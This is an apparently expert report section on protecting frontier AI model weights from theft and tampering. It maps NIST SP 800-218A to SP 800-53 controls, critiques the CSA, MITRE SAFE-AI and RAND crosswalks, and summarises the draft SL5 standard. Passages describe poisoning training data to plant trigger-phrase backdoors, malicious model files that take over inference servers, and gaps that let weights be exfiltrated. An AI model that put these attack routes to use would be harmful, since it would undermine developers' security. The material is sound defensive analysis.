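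Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, argue that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for any other software. For weights, this is mostly right about which controls to use, since rules on approvals, network traffic and separation existed long before frontier models. It is less convincing about the values to set for them. A company that leaks some customer records each day has a limited problem at first, but a developer with the same slow leak may eventually lose a complete model.

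Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that any stakeholder can write an overlay. A group of developers could agree on values for AC-3(2) and SC-7(10) now and offer them to NIST for NISTIR 8605C. The group would also need controls for how its members build the model and its software, and NIST intends to take much of that material from SP 800-218A.

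## Using NIST SP 800-218A for development and training

NIST wrote SP 800-53 for information systems in general, and its controls never mention model weights. SP 800-218A mentions weights and covers the training data and software that produce them. But it leaves each developer to decide how strong the protection should be, and its scope ends when the model goes into service.

### Origin and legal standing

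President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told NIST to write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use foundation models are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and published the companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), that July. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

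Revoking the order didn't withdraw the profile. NIST issued the profile under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and its use by private organizations was always voluntary. The profile reprints the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so readers can understand the profile without the order. NIST still presents the profile as final and plans to map SP 800-53 controls to it. A large developer can make the profile binding on itself by promising to follow it in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53.

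The profile extends SP 800-218 and, according to NIST, should not be used without it. Version 1.1 of that framework dates from February 2022. In December 2025, in response to a newer executive order, NIST published a draft of its successor, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*. NIST planned to finish it by March 31, 2026, but the project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final when it was updated on April 13. Anyone starting a mapping should check whether that has changed. NIST's *News and Updates* lists no revision of the profile itself.

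The draft of version 1.2 adds practices for continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable updates (PS.4), but it doesn't include the profile's material on weights. PS.1 in the draft protects "all forms of code", while PS.1 in the profile protects code and data. Once version 1.2 is final, a supplier that declares compliance only with that version will therefore have promised nothing specific about weights.

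### How to read a task

Both documents sort their practices into four groups: preparing the organization (PO), protecting software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice consists of one or more tasks. The profile has 48, six of them new. PS.1.3 protects weights and configuration data, PO.5.3 calls for monitoring of development environments, and the other four (PS.1.2 and PW.3.1 to PW.3.3) concern training data.

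For each task, NIST suggests a priority of high, medium or low. It adds recommendations (R), which an organization should carry out, considerations (C), which it should think about carrying out, and notes (N), which only provide information. The last column refers to related guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. For example, PS.1.1.C1 is the first consideration under task PS.1.1: "Consider preventing all human access to model weights."

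The letter in an item's identifier matters when someone claims to follow the profile. PS.1.1.C1 is a consideration, so a developer that discusses it and rejects it has still done what NIST suggested. The recommendations are flexible too, because NIST expects organizations to "adapt, customize, and omit" items according to their own view of the risk.

The same task number can also refer to different tasks in different documents. PW.3.1 once covered telling suppliers about security requirements, but NIST later moved that task to PO.1.3, and the profile reuses PW.3.1 for checking training data. An old crosswalk may therefore pair PW.3.1 with a control on supplier contracts, so a mapping should give the document and version next to each number.

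### The tasks against theft

Under PS.1.3, developers should protect weights and configuration data "from unauthorized access and modification". NIST gives this high priority and recommends keeping weights apart from training data, continuously monitoring their confidentiality and integrity, and giving people and programs only the access they need. It also recommends "risk-proportionate" practices such as encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments.

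Encryption, multi-party authorization and air gaps make theft harder. Hashes and signatures reveal tampering but don't prevent copying. NIST offers all five only as examples, so a developer that expects an OC2 attacker and only encrypts and hashes its weights could truthfully claim to follow PS.1.3, as could one that expects an OC4 attacker and uses all five.

NIST's strictest advice, in PS.1.1 on storage, is to permit only indirect access to weights. A researcher sends a job to a service that loads the model, runs the job and returns the results, so the researcher never receives the file. If the hypothetical developer followed this recommendation, most of the 40 people with read access could keep working without being able to copy the weights. The people who run the storage and the service would still need close attention.

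This recommendation would probably do more to prevent theft than the rest of the profile, but it is easy to avoid. A developer could decide that 40 researchers need direct access and argue that this satisfies the more general recommendation on least privilege in PS.1.3. To learn which reading the company chose, an assessor should ask how many people can open the weight file.

The remaining tasks support these two. PW.1.1 includes the theft of weights among the threats a developer should model, but does not specify an attacker. PO.5.1 requires separate, protected environments for development, training and testing. PO.5.3 adds monitoring, with an alert when activity involving a model "passes a risk threshold". The developer sets that threshold, so an alert could come after 1 GB of unusual copying or after 500 GB.

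### One checkpoint from training to service

Checkpoint 2,160, the last hourly save of the hypothetical developer's 90-day training run, contains the finished 1 TB of weights.

The training job writes the checkpoint from the processors' memory to storage. PO.5.1 and PO.5.3 cover the training environment, and PS.1.3 covers the weights. The job's account needs to write checkpoints and to read them back after a hardware failure. The engineers who started the job may not need to read them, but an engineer who can edit the training script could make it write a second copy somewhere else. NIST recommends least privilege and continuous monitoring for training pipelines. The developer still has to decide who can change the script and whether a second person must approve the change.

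Once the checkpoint is in storage, PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 apply. The developer makes a backup, and three researchers copy the file to other machines for testing, so there are now five copies. The profile mentions an inventory only in a note to PS.3.1, a low-priority task on archiving releases. According to the note, the organization may need to add models and their components to its asset inventories "at this time", meaning at release. The other 2,159 checkpoints and the researchers' copies might never appear in the inventory.

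None of the 48 tasks includes deleting old weights, and several give the developer reasons to keep them. PS.3.1 calls for archiving each release, and RV.2.2 recommends criteria for returning to an earlier version of a model if the current one is found to be unsafe. These precautions are sensible, but they don't require keeping every hourly save. If the developer kept the last 48 checkpoints and one from each full week of training, it would have 60 to protect instead of 2,160.

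Giving each checkpoint its own encryption key would make deletion more reliable. When the developer destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including any it has forgotten. This doesn't help if someone has already decrypted a copy.

Finally, the developer releases the model by copying it to 50 inference servers. PS.2.1 recommends hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, so customers can confirm that nobody has altered them. A developer that serves its own model can use the same signature to check the file on each server. But NIST excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems from the profile's scope. Although PS.1.1 recommends minimizing direct access to models wherever they are "stored or executed", the profile doesn't address how much data may leave an inference site or who may log in to repair a server.

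If a cloud partner owns those servers, NIST suggests an agreement that assigns each task to one of the parties and states how each party will show that it has completed its tasks. The hypothetical developer should add weight deletion to that agreement, because the partner may otherwise keep disks or backups after the model is retired.

### Poisoning and tampering

A stolen copy of checkpoint 2,160 would pass the same signature check as the 50 legitimate copies. Signatures protect integrity by showing that nobody has altered the file, but theft is a failure of confidentiality. SP 800-218A is more thorough on integrity, which it covers from a model's training data to its release.

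Training data needs protection because an attacker can poison it, for example by planting documents that teach the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. PS.1.2 calls for protecting the data from unauthorized access and changes. PW.3.1 calls for checking it for poisoning and tampering before use, with methods such as anomaly detection and filtering. PW.3.2 calls for tracking the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it, and documenting which data has no known origin.

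These tasks work best together. The developer can compute a hash when it collects a set of documents and again just before training. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the documents in between. However, the hashes will also match if a document was already poisoned when the developer collected it, so the developer still needs the content checks in PW.3.1. NIST lists methods for those checks but sets no minimum detection rate.

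The build process, which turns source code and data into a finished product, raises a similar problem. For ordinary software, Booth and colleagues' draft of version 1.2 suggests reproducible builds, which let another team rebuild a program from its source code and compare the results. Repeating a frontier training run would cost far too much for a routine check, and even then, small differences in the order of calculations could change the weights. A signature on checkpoint 2,160 can therefore prove that the file is the one the developer signed, but not that the training run was clean.

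Booth and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the profile. They advise developers to apply secure practices fully where they can, apply them as far as possible elsewhere, and document what those practices don't cover. The hypothetical developer could record its training code versions, its data hashes and the account that launched each job. If the model later behaved strangely, investigators would at least know which inputs to examine.

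PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for malware and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker can trigger. Scanning for known malware is routine, but a backdoor in the weights is much harder to find, and NIST warns that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly without difficulty. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skilled attacker has not planted a backdoor, and a mapping should mark backdoor scanning under PW.7.2 as a missing test.

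Poor integrity can also lead to theft. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a server loads the file. An attacker who slips such a file into the release process could take control of an inference server and send its weights elsewhere. Under PW.6.1, NIST suggests considering safer formats that reduce this risk, but gives the task low priority. A developer that faces OC4 should make safer formats a requirement, since a format that stores only numbers and labels removes this route with little effort. For models that come from outside, which carry the same risk, NIST recommends verifying and scanning them before use under PW.4.4.

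### Adding strength from SP 800-53

NIST deliberately doesn't specify how strong controls must be. In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues explain that the framework describes outcomes, not how to achieve them, so that organizations of any size can use it. Any frequency it mentions is "notional", and each organization has to define terms such as "sensitive data" and "well-secured" for itself. This is reasonable for a framework that also has to suit a five-person software company, but it means that almost every gap in the profile is an unspecified value, which the developer has to fill with a control from another source.

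The profile's task table doesn't include SP 800-53 in its reference column, although the parent framework's does. The draft lists seven SP 800-53 controls for PS.1.1, including AC-3 on enforcing access rules and SC-28 on protecting stored information. For PO.5.1 it lists SC-7 and two of its enhancements. Neither list contains AC-3(2) on dual authorization or SC-7(10) on exfiltration, so a crosswalk copied from these references would miss two of the most important controls for weights.

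The table shows how the hypothetical developer could complete the profile.

| Profile task | What it leaves open | SP 800-53 control to add | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1, least privilege in storage | How often anyone checks who has access | AC-6(7), review of user privileges | Monthly, for everyone who can read weights |
| PS.1.3, multi-party authorization | Whether to use it, and for which actions | AC-3(2), dual authorization | Every export, and any decryption outside an approved job |
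| PO.5.1, separate environments | How much data may leave | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | 10 GB a day from the training site, with monthly tests |
| PS.2.1, hashes and signatures | Whether servers must check them | SI-7(1), integrity checks | Each time a server loads the weights |
| PS.3.1, note on inventories | Which copies to count, and when | CM-12, information location | Every copy, from creation to deletion |
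| None | When to destroy old checkpoints | SI-12(3), information disposal | Daily during training, keeping the last 48 and one a week |

SP 800-218A complements control CM-12 in SP 800-53, which requires an organization to document where chosen information is located and who has access to it. The profile helps the organization choose by listing what needs protection, such as weights, reward models (which score a model's outputs during training) and training pipelines. An assessor can examine the SP 800-53 requirements once the developer has filled in the values they leave open.

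The hypothetical developer also needs evidence that it follows the resulting practices. PO.3.3 recommends configuring tools to record the security work they do, for example by producing attestations of where a training dataset came from. For the parent framework, CIS and SAFECode (2026) have updated a guide that links practices to the evidence a developer can show for them. Their announcement describes new material on writing software with AI and building applications that use it, but doesn't mention weights. The developer would have to specify the evidence for weight security itself, starting with the list of copies, the log of approved exports and the record of deleted checkpoints.

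## Using published AI control matrices and crosswalks

Completing SP 800-218A with controls from SP 800-53 one task at a time is slow, so several organizations have published control matrices that list safeguards for AI systems, often next to their counterparts in other standards. Three deal with model weights to some extent: the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, MITRE's SAFE-AI, and the numbered controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*. They are good checklists, but their published cross-references to SP 800-53 omit both the two-person rule, AC-3(2), and the control on exfiltration, SC-7(10).

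### Who made them, and for whom

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry body, released a control matrix for AI in July 2025, building on its existing matrix for cloud services. The current edition has 247 controls in 18 domains and includes everything in the cloud matrix (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It is intended for organizations ranging from companies that train models to customers that only use them. The package also contains a 320-question assessment, guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls, and mappings to other frameworks. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) treats these supporting materials as at least as important as the controls added to the cloud matrix.

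For its mappings, CSA compared each of its controls with the other framework and recorded no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. These ratings are coarser than the set relationships in NIST's method. A partial gap could mean that the other framework's requirement is a subset of CSA's control, or only that the two overlap.

The mappings also lack a separate table for either of the two standards that matter most for weights, ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. The Cloud Security Alliance's first-edition page, *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), claims a mapping to ISO 27001 but lists no separate file for it. CSA's draft table for ISO/IEC 42001, released for public comment as *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, was "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002". The five mappings Bregkou lists for version 1.1 cover ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, NIST's AI risk documents, BSI AIC4 (a German catalogue for AI cloud services),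 and AIUC-1 (a certification for AI agents). To map the AI Controls Matrix to SP 800-53, a developer needs a third party's table, such as Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025) maps threats to AI systems directly to SP 800-53 controls. It comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and its threats are related to MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. For each threat, it lists separate controls for four parts of a system: its environment, software platform, models and data. It covers 40 threats and 100 controls, and explains in prose each threat and the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

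Kressel and colleagues wrote mainly for people who secure and assess AI-enabled systems, and they expect most organizations to acquire language models rather than train them. A few rows mention Google's document-reading service or the US tax agency, which suggests that some of the work came from a review of form-processing software, a setting very different from a frontier developer's.

RAND's *Security Controls Related to Model Weights* is an appendix table of 19 controls, numbered from MW.ACA-1 to MW.VM-2. RAND matched each control to threats listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks, and BIML, a research institute for machine-learning security. The table gives a reason for every control but doesn't map them to ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53, so a developer would have to add those mappings itself.

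### What they contain on weight theft

The AI Controls Matrix has a Model Security domain with 13 controls. Bregkou lists "model weights protection" among the subjects the domain addresses, but none of the 13 control specifications in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) mentions theft. Three concern documentation, and others deal with attacks on a model's behavior, drops in its performance, or the risks of using open models.

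The controls closest to the weights protect their integrity. MDS-08 requires a developer to compare cryptographic hashes of its checkpoints at least once a year, depending on the risk, and after they change hands. MDS-09 requires models to be signed, and the signature to be checked whenever a model changes hands or a system loads it from storage. This fills a gap in ISO/IEC 27001, which has no specific check that a server loads the right weights. Neither control would stop or reveal a theft, since copying a file doesn't change its hash.

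MDS-01, which covers the training pipeline, is more relevant to weight theft. CSA advises model providers to limit access to the pipeline's code repository with multi-factor authentication and least privilege, but the checkpoints the pipeline produces are usually stored in a separate system with its own access list.

Theft does appear in the guidance for other domains, which a developer that read only the Model Security domain would miss. Under SEF-01, on security incidents, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) tells model providers to define incident categories that include model theft, which is useful because the three state AI laws would leave most quiet thefts unreported. CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to make sure that logs record access to model weights.

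SAFE-AI covers weight theft under "Model exposure", one of its 40 threats. Kressel and colleagues describe attackers who extract a trained model directly or learn enough to build an equivalent. They recommend treating models as sensitive assets and list 15 controls, including access enforcement (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6) and protection of stored information (SC-28). A separate row for insiders adds an insider threat program (PM-12), though they warn that these controls can't eliminate the risk.

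RAND's guide treats weight protection as a separate subject, with 19 controls for access, storage, networks, buildings, backups and patching. RAND graded controls by attacker in its 2024 report, but it does not do so here, and none of the 19 includes a number. Five call for encryption, which gives limited protection once a server has decrypted the weights to run the model. The six controls highlighted in the guide's main text all concern access, storage or encryption.

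MW.BR-1, one of RAND's entries, calls for regular backups of the weights. RAND lists model theft among the threats it mitigates, but backups could make theft easier because each one is another copy to steal. The hypothetical developer should count MW.BR-1 only as a recovery measure.

RAND's guide also puts weights in the deployment phase. A company that works through the phases in order might not add weight controls until launch, when its checkpoints have already been in storage for months. MW.CPMW-2, which protects weights "during generation and storage", is the table's main sign that this work has to start earlier.

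### Five measures traced

One way to judge a matrix is to start from the measures that the weights need and follow its references. The hypothetical developer could test five measures:

- a list of every copy of the weights and every key
- approval by two people for each export
- a limit of 10 GB a day on data leaving the training site
- restricted interfaces, which let researchers run jobs on the weights without receiving the file
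- accelerator attestation, in which a processor that trains or runs the model proves its identity and software before it receives the decryption key

The table shows which controls each measure maps to. The references for the AI Controls Matrix come from Open Security Architecture, and those for SAFE-AI come from its own list. Neither source has a column for ISO/IEC 27001, so the last column gives the control closest in meaning. "Intersects" means that the control and the measure overlap, but a developer could satisfy the control without having the measure.

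| Measure | From the AI Controls Matrix to SP 800-53 | From SAFE-AI to SP 800-53 | Nearest ISO/IEC 27001 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | CM-8, component inventory: intersects | No inventory control | 5.9, inventory of assets: intersects |
| Two-person approval | AC-5, separation of duties: intersects | AC-5: intersects | 5.3, separation of duties: intersects |
| Egress limit | SC-7, boundary protection: intersects | SC-7: intersects | 8.12, data leakage prevention: intersects |
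| Restricted interfaces | AC-6, least privilege: intersects | AC-6: intersects | 8.3, access restriction: intersects |
| Accelerator attestation | IA-3, device identification: intersects | IA-3: intersects | 8.5, secure authentication: intersects |

The AI Controls Matrix has links to all five measures and SAFE-AI to four, but none of these nine links guarantees that the measure is in place. The developer could satisfy every linked control and still let one administrator copy the weights out. A spreadsheet with a tick for each link would show the measures as covered anyway.

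CM-8 is a sensible but inadequate match for the weight inventory because it requires a list of system components, such as machines and software. The developer could list every researcher's computer without recording that three of them hold the weights. CM-12, which covers the location of information the organization chooses, is a much closer match, but it isn't in Open Security Architecture's table or SAFE-AI's list. RAND includes an inventory, MW.ISM-2, but only for production models, so it could omit the research copies and most of the 2,160 checkpoints.

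The control for the egress limit is hard to find. SAFE-AI includes SC-7, but its threat table lists SC-7 against data poisoning and leaves it out of the row on model exposure. A security team that looked up theft would find 15 controls, none of them for the network boundary. Similarly, IA-3 appears only in the row on backdoors and malware, although a false server that receives the decryption key could give a thief the weights.

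Most of the decisive requirements are in SP 800-53's control enhancements. Open Security Architecture's table contains only base controls. SAFE-AI includes 11 enhancements among its 100 controls, but not the ones in the next table.

| Measure | Closer control in SP 800-53 | Gap in SP 800-53 | Gap in ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | CM-12, information location | Unset value | Unset value |
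| Two-person approval | AC-3(2), dual authorization | Unset value | Missing requirement |
| Egress limit | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Unset value | Missing requirement |
| Restricted interfaces | AC-6, with direct reading of weights ruled out | Unset value | Unset value |
| Accelerator attestation | IA-3(4), device attestation | Unset value, perhaps also missing means | Missing requirement |

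Attestation's classification is the least certain. SP 800-53 has a control for it, but whether today's accelerators can supply proof that would withstand an OC4 attacker depends on the hardware. RAND's table has no entry for attestation, two-person approval or an egress limit. Its closest entry to a restricted interface is MW.SSI-2, which isolates weight storage from external access but barely addresses access by researchers inside the company.

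This audit tests the cross-references, and a careful developer who follows a matrix's detailed guidance might still adopt some of the measures. But developers use crosswalks to avoid reading everything, and one who relied on these would miss the measures that most directly limit theft.

### How crosswalks mislead

Some of these weaknesses come from treating one broad control as proof of many specific ones. Open Security Architecture pairs SC-12, SP 800-53's control on managing cryptographic keys, with 16 controls in the AI Controls Matrix. SC-12 lets an organization define its own requirements for generating, distributing, storing and destroying keys, so the hypothetical developer could write one vague sentence of requirements and still mark all 16 controls as met. The pairing is reasonable in the other direction, since each of the 16 can contribute evidence for SC-12.

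Chaining two tables makes such errors harder to see. Open Security Architecture's table pairs MDS-03, CSA's control on model documentation, with CA-8, which covers penetration testing. If a company linked an ISO/IEC 42001 documentation requirement to MDS-03, a natural match, and then used the table to continue to SP 800-53, its spreadsheet would present documentation as evidence of penetration testing. The same table lists MDS-09, on model signatures, under two privacy controls, so anyone who continued from there to ISO/IEC 27001 would reach the wrong controls.

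Anyone who read the two controls side by side would catch either mistake. But the table has no rationale column, so readers can't quickly tell a considered match from an accidental one. RAND's one-sentence reasons are more useful, even when they are wrong, because readers can dispute them.

A vendor could quote different coverage percentages from the same crosswalk, depending on how it counts partial matches. According to Bregkou, 145 of CSA's 247 controls have no gap with ISO/IEC 42001, 97 have a partial gap and 5 have a full gap. Coverage is 59 percent if only complete matches count, 78 percent if partial matches count as half, and 98 percent if they count as full matches.

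The match rate also depends on which controls are counted. AIUC-1 has complete matches for only 70 of the 247 controls, or 28 percent, but Bregkou still rates its alignment as high because AIUC-1 leaves 97 of the missing controls to other standards by design, such as ISO/IEC 27001. Excluding those 97 controls raises the match rate to 47 percent. That may be a fairer comparison, but the higher figure is useful only to a company that has the other standards in place.

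Even an agreed formula counts every row equally. If the hypothetical developer adds the five audited measures to CSA's 247 controls, the matrix has 252 rows. If it implements all 247 controls and none of the five measures, it scores 98 percent. If it implements all five but neglects 20 of CSA's controls on documentation and other subjects, it scores only 92 percent, although its weights are probably much better protected. The developer should therefore report the five separately from the 247, as "0 of 5" or "5 of 5".

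Old editions cause errors that are harder to notice, because the same control number can refer to different controls in different versions. CSA released *AICMv1.0.3 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) on February 23 and the guidelines for version 1.1 on June 22. Open Security Architecture's table uses version 1.0.3 and pairs LOG-13 with AU-5, which covers responses to logging failures. In version 1.1, LOG-13 covers records of who enters a building, and logging failures are under LOG-14.

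Other rows are off by one in the same way. The old table pairs LOG-09 with the protection of audit records, which is LOG-10 in the new edition. CSA seems to have inserted a new LOG-08, on removing sensitive data from logs, and moved the later numbers up. A developer that pasted the old pairings beside the new titles would get several wrong rows, with no broken references to reveal the errors.

SAFE-AI is also dated. Kressel and colleagues wrote it before NIST began its overlay project, partly because NIST had not revised its control catalogue for AI, and they used an older release of SP 800-53. Their column of NIST baselines needs checking. It marks PM-12, the insider threat program, as part of the low, moderate and high baselines, whereas NIST keeps program management controls outside all three. A company that trusted the column might assume that adopting a baseline had given it an insider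 threat program.

### What they are good for

Dividing work among suppliers is where the AI Controls Matrix helps most. It defines five roles:

- a model provider, which trains and distributes models
- a cloud service provider, which supplies the infrastructure
- an orchestrated service provider, which runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems
- an application provider, which builds products on models
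- an AI customer, which uses the result

CSA's implementation guidelines then assign tasks to these roles. For MDS-01, the model provider secures the training pipeline's code and divides it into segments, while sharing credential management and log monitoring with the cloud provider. For MDS-09, every role except the customer must verify signatures when a model moves. The guidelines mark MDS-12, on assessing open models, as not applicable to model providers, but customers share responsibility for it.

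The hypothetical developer could attach this division to its contract with a cloud partner. It would still need to add terms for the five audited measures, such as which company enforces the egress limit and whose staff may approve an export. It would also have to read the guidelines for more than one role, because a company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it is both a model provider and an application provider. If it owns its data centers, it also takes on the cloud provider's tasks.

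When a system uses an outside AI service, Kressel and colleagues expect most of the relevant controls to be hybrid, meaning that the supplier carries out part of each one and the user carries out the rest. The developer has to record the exact split. For example, if a cloud partner encrypts the disks and the developer manages the keys, an entry that reads "encryption: inherited" would leave nobody responsible for checking who can use the keys.

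The matrices also let a developer use the same evidence more than once. A log of every attempt to read the weights could satisfy CSA's auditors under LOG-07, support an assessment of AU-2 in SP 800-53, and show that the developer follows PS.1.3, the task in SP 800-218A on protecting weights. The developer would design the log for the strictest of these uses and make one request, instead of three, to the engineers who run the storage system.

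Some of CSA's audit steps are useful even to a developer that uses no other part of the matrix. In one, auditors confirm that outside audits include the training environment, which is the system most likely to fall outside an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a FedRAMP boundary. In another, they compare the list of models with the records of training jobs. A job whose model is missing from the list is a good place to look for forgotten checkpoints. Auditors could extend the comparison to individual copies of each model.

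CSA runs a public registry called STAR, where suppliers can submit their answers to the questionnaire for Level 1 or obtain a third-party audit for Level 2. A developer can start by comparing its suppliers' answers to the same questions. However, a Level 1 entry is only the supplier's own account, and neither level specifies an attacker such as OC4, so the developer should follow up with any supplier that can access the weights.

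Shared control numbers shorten conversations with suppliers. A supplier can answer "Does your service verify signatures under MDS-09 each time it loads our model?" with a configuration file and a log, but will probably answer a general question like "Is our model secure?" with marketing material.

SAFE-AI's column on remaining risk is also worth copying, since most crosswalks list only matching controls. In its own mapping, the developer could note beside AC-3(2) that two approvers who collude can still export the weights, and beside SC-7(10) that the egress limit only slows a thief, so someone has to monitor the traffic.

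## Writing an overlay: the SL5 draft standard

An overlay spares each developer from selecting and completing the strictest SP 800-53 controls on its own. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far at an overlay for SL5, RAND's top level of protection. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, but it is already a useful model of how to write an overlay, and it shows some of the limits of SP 800-53.

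### Who wrote it, and against which attacker

The authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that started in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders. By March 2026, when the draft appeared, the technical track alone had 100 people. Those who agreed to be named include the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Thiergart and colleagues caution that being named doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document.

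The stated attacker is RAND's OC5, a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The main use case is a company that has almost fully automated its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, which would give other states a strong reason to steal those models.

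The draft protects "covered models", their inputs and outputs, and research and software that could help a rival build similar models. A model is covered if it passes capability thresholds that a company sets for itself, so the company could follow every entry in the draft and still leave its best model outside the draft's scope.

The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company can't put up a shielded building or get new security features into a chip in six months, so version 0.1 of the draft covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead. It leaves out measures such as password policies, which a company can change in a week.

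### From the outer network to the weights

The outermost layer is the SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its covered models. The network is air-gapped, which here means it has no connection to any outside network, including the internet. It can still span several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted links.

Weight enclaves are isolated segments within this network. They contain the weights and the systems that need direct access to them for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally). Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves.

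An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may open an interactive coding session inside one. Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical developer wants to try a new fine-tuning method. She writes and debugs the code in the wider SL5 network, perhaps with a less sensitive model, and submits it for testing and signing. The enclave then runs the job and sends her the results, but never the weight file, over a connection with a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data. Experiments that AI models design and run also take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

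Any transfer too large for the egress limit has to go on encrypted physical media. At the hypothetical developer's limit of 10 GB a day, that would include any copy of the final weights sent to another site.

Training one model at several sites is much harder under this rule. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, normally many times an hour. With drives, they might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues offer this as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but acknowledge that geographically distributed training may prove infeasible. A company planning to train at several sites needs to resolve this before it buys land for them.

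Data from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag. Only data that passes may move inside. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so data that passes may still be unsafe.

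The hypothetical developer couldn't use this architecture to answer customers' prompts over the internet, because the network prohibits external connections. It could offer customers a less capable model and keep its best one for internal use. If it also served its best model from ordinary inference sites, a thief could steal the weights there without breaching the enclave.

### Three kinds of entry

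The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls from 10 of SP 800-53's 20 families. Communications protection has 11, supply chain risk has 9, acquisition and system integrity have 5 each, and access control has 4. Physical protection and personnel have 3 each, and configuration, device identification and program management have 1 each. The 43 include all eight weight-related controls compared earlier with NIST's baselines, such as AC-3(2) on dual authorization and SC-7(10) on exfiltration.

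Each entry reprints NIST's requirement and then adds values, guidance or both. In 19 entries, Thiergart and colleagues fill in at least one blank in the requirement. For example, PE-3(8) requires access control vestibules, which are small spaces between two sets of interlocking doors that stop a stranger from following an employee inside. NIST leaves the locations to the organization, while the draft requires them at every entrance to and exit from the hardened areas that house the SL5 network, which an assessor can check by walking around the building.

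Another 23 entries add guidance without filling in a blank. CM-7(5), which allows only approved software to run, is one of them. The company still decides how often to review its list of approved programs, but the guidance bans interactive coding in enclaves and requires all code to be tested and signed. Many companies already have some version of this control, but the guidance makes it much stricter.

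The remaining entry, SR-13, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, because SP 800-53 has no SR-13. It requires an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each one provides and how critical it is. Nine other entries use SP 800-53 controls but mainly require the company to apply SP 800-161. These add little for a reader who already has that guide, and they don't specify how much inspection or testing would stop an OC5 attacker.

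Of the 23 guidance entries, 16 have blanks in NIST's text that the draft doesn't formally fill. Sometimes the guidance supplies the answer anyway. For example, SC-32 requires an organization to separate the components it chooses, and the guidance makes weight enclaves separate domains. AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve the actions an organization chooses, remains more open. The guidance emphasizes operations on covered models and their encryption keys, so a company could hardly leave out weight exports, but it could still decide that a routine backup needs only one person's approval. A developer that adopts the draft should therefore specify these actions itself.

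### Building rules from the intelligence agencies

SP 800-53 covers who may enter a facility and how an organization monitors access, but not how to construct the facility. Thiergart and colleagues found no direct equivalent in it for their construction requirements, so these count as missing requirements. They turned to ICD 705, a 2010 directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, and its technical standards. These govern sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms where US agencies handle some of their most closely guarded intelligence.

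In SCIF terminology, a Red Zone is a hardened area where people may process or store protected information. Every system with network access to that information must be in one. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and no windows except those required by a safety code. Shielding blocks radio signals, and separate power equipment prevents an attacker from learning anything from the building's electricity use. All equipment connects by cable, and people can't bring in phones or other wireless devices.

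Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the 5-minute limit presumably applies to weight enclaves.

The draft is stricter than ordinary SCIF rules in at least one respect. SCIFs need hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that carry unencrypted traffic out of the secure area. The draft requires these conduits for all traffic leaving the Red Zone from a weight enclave, encrypted or not. It also requires shielded racks for computers that process covered models. The racks must reduce leaking signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues are still considering whether a lower figure would be enough.

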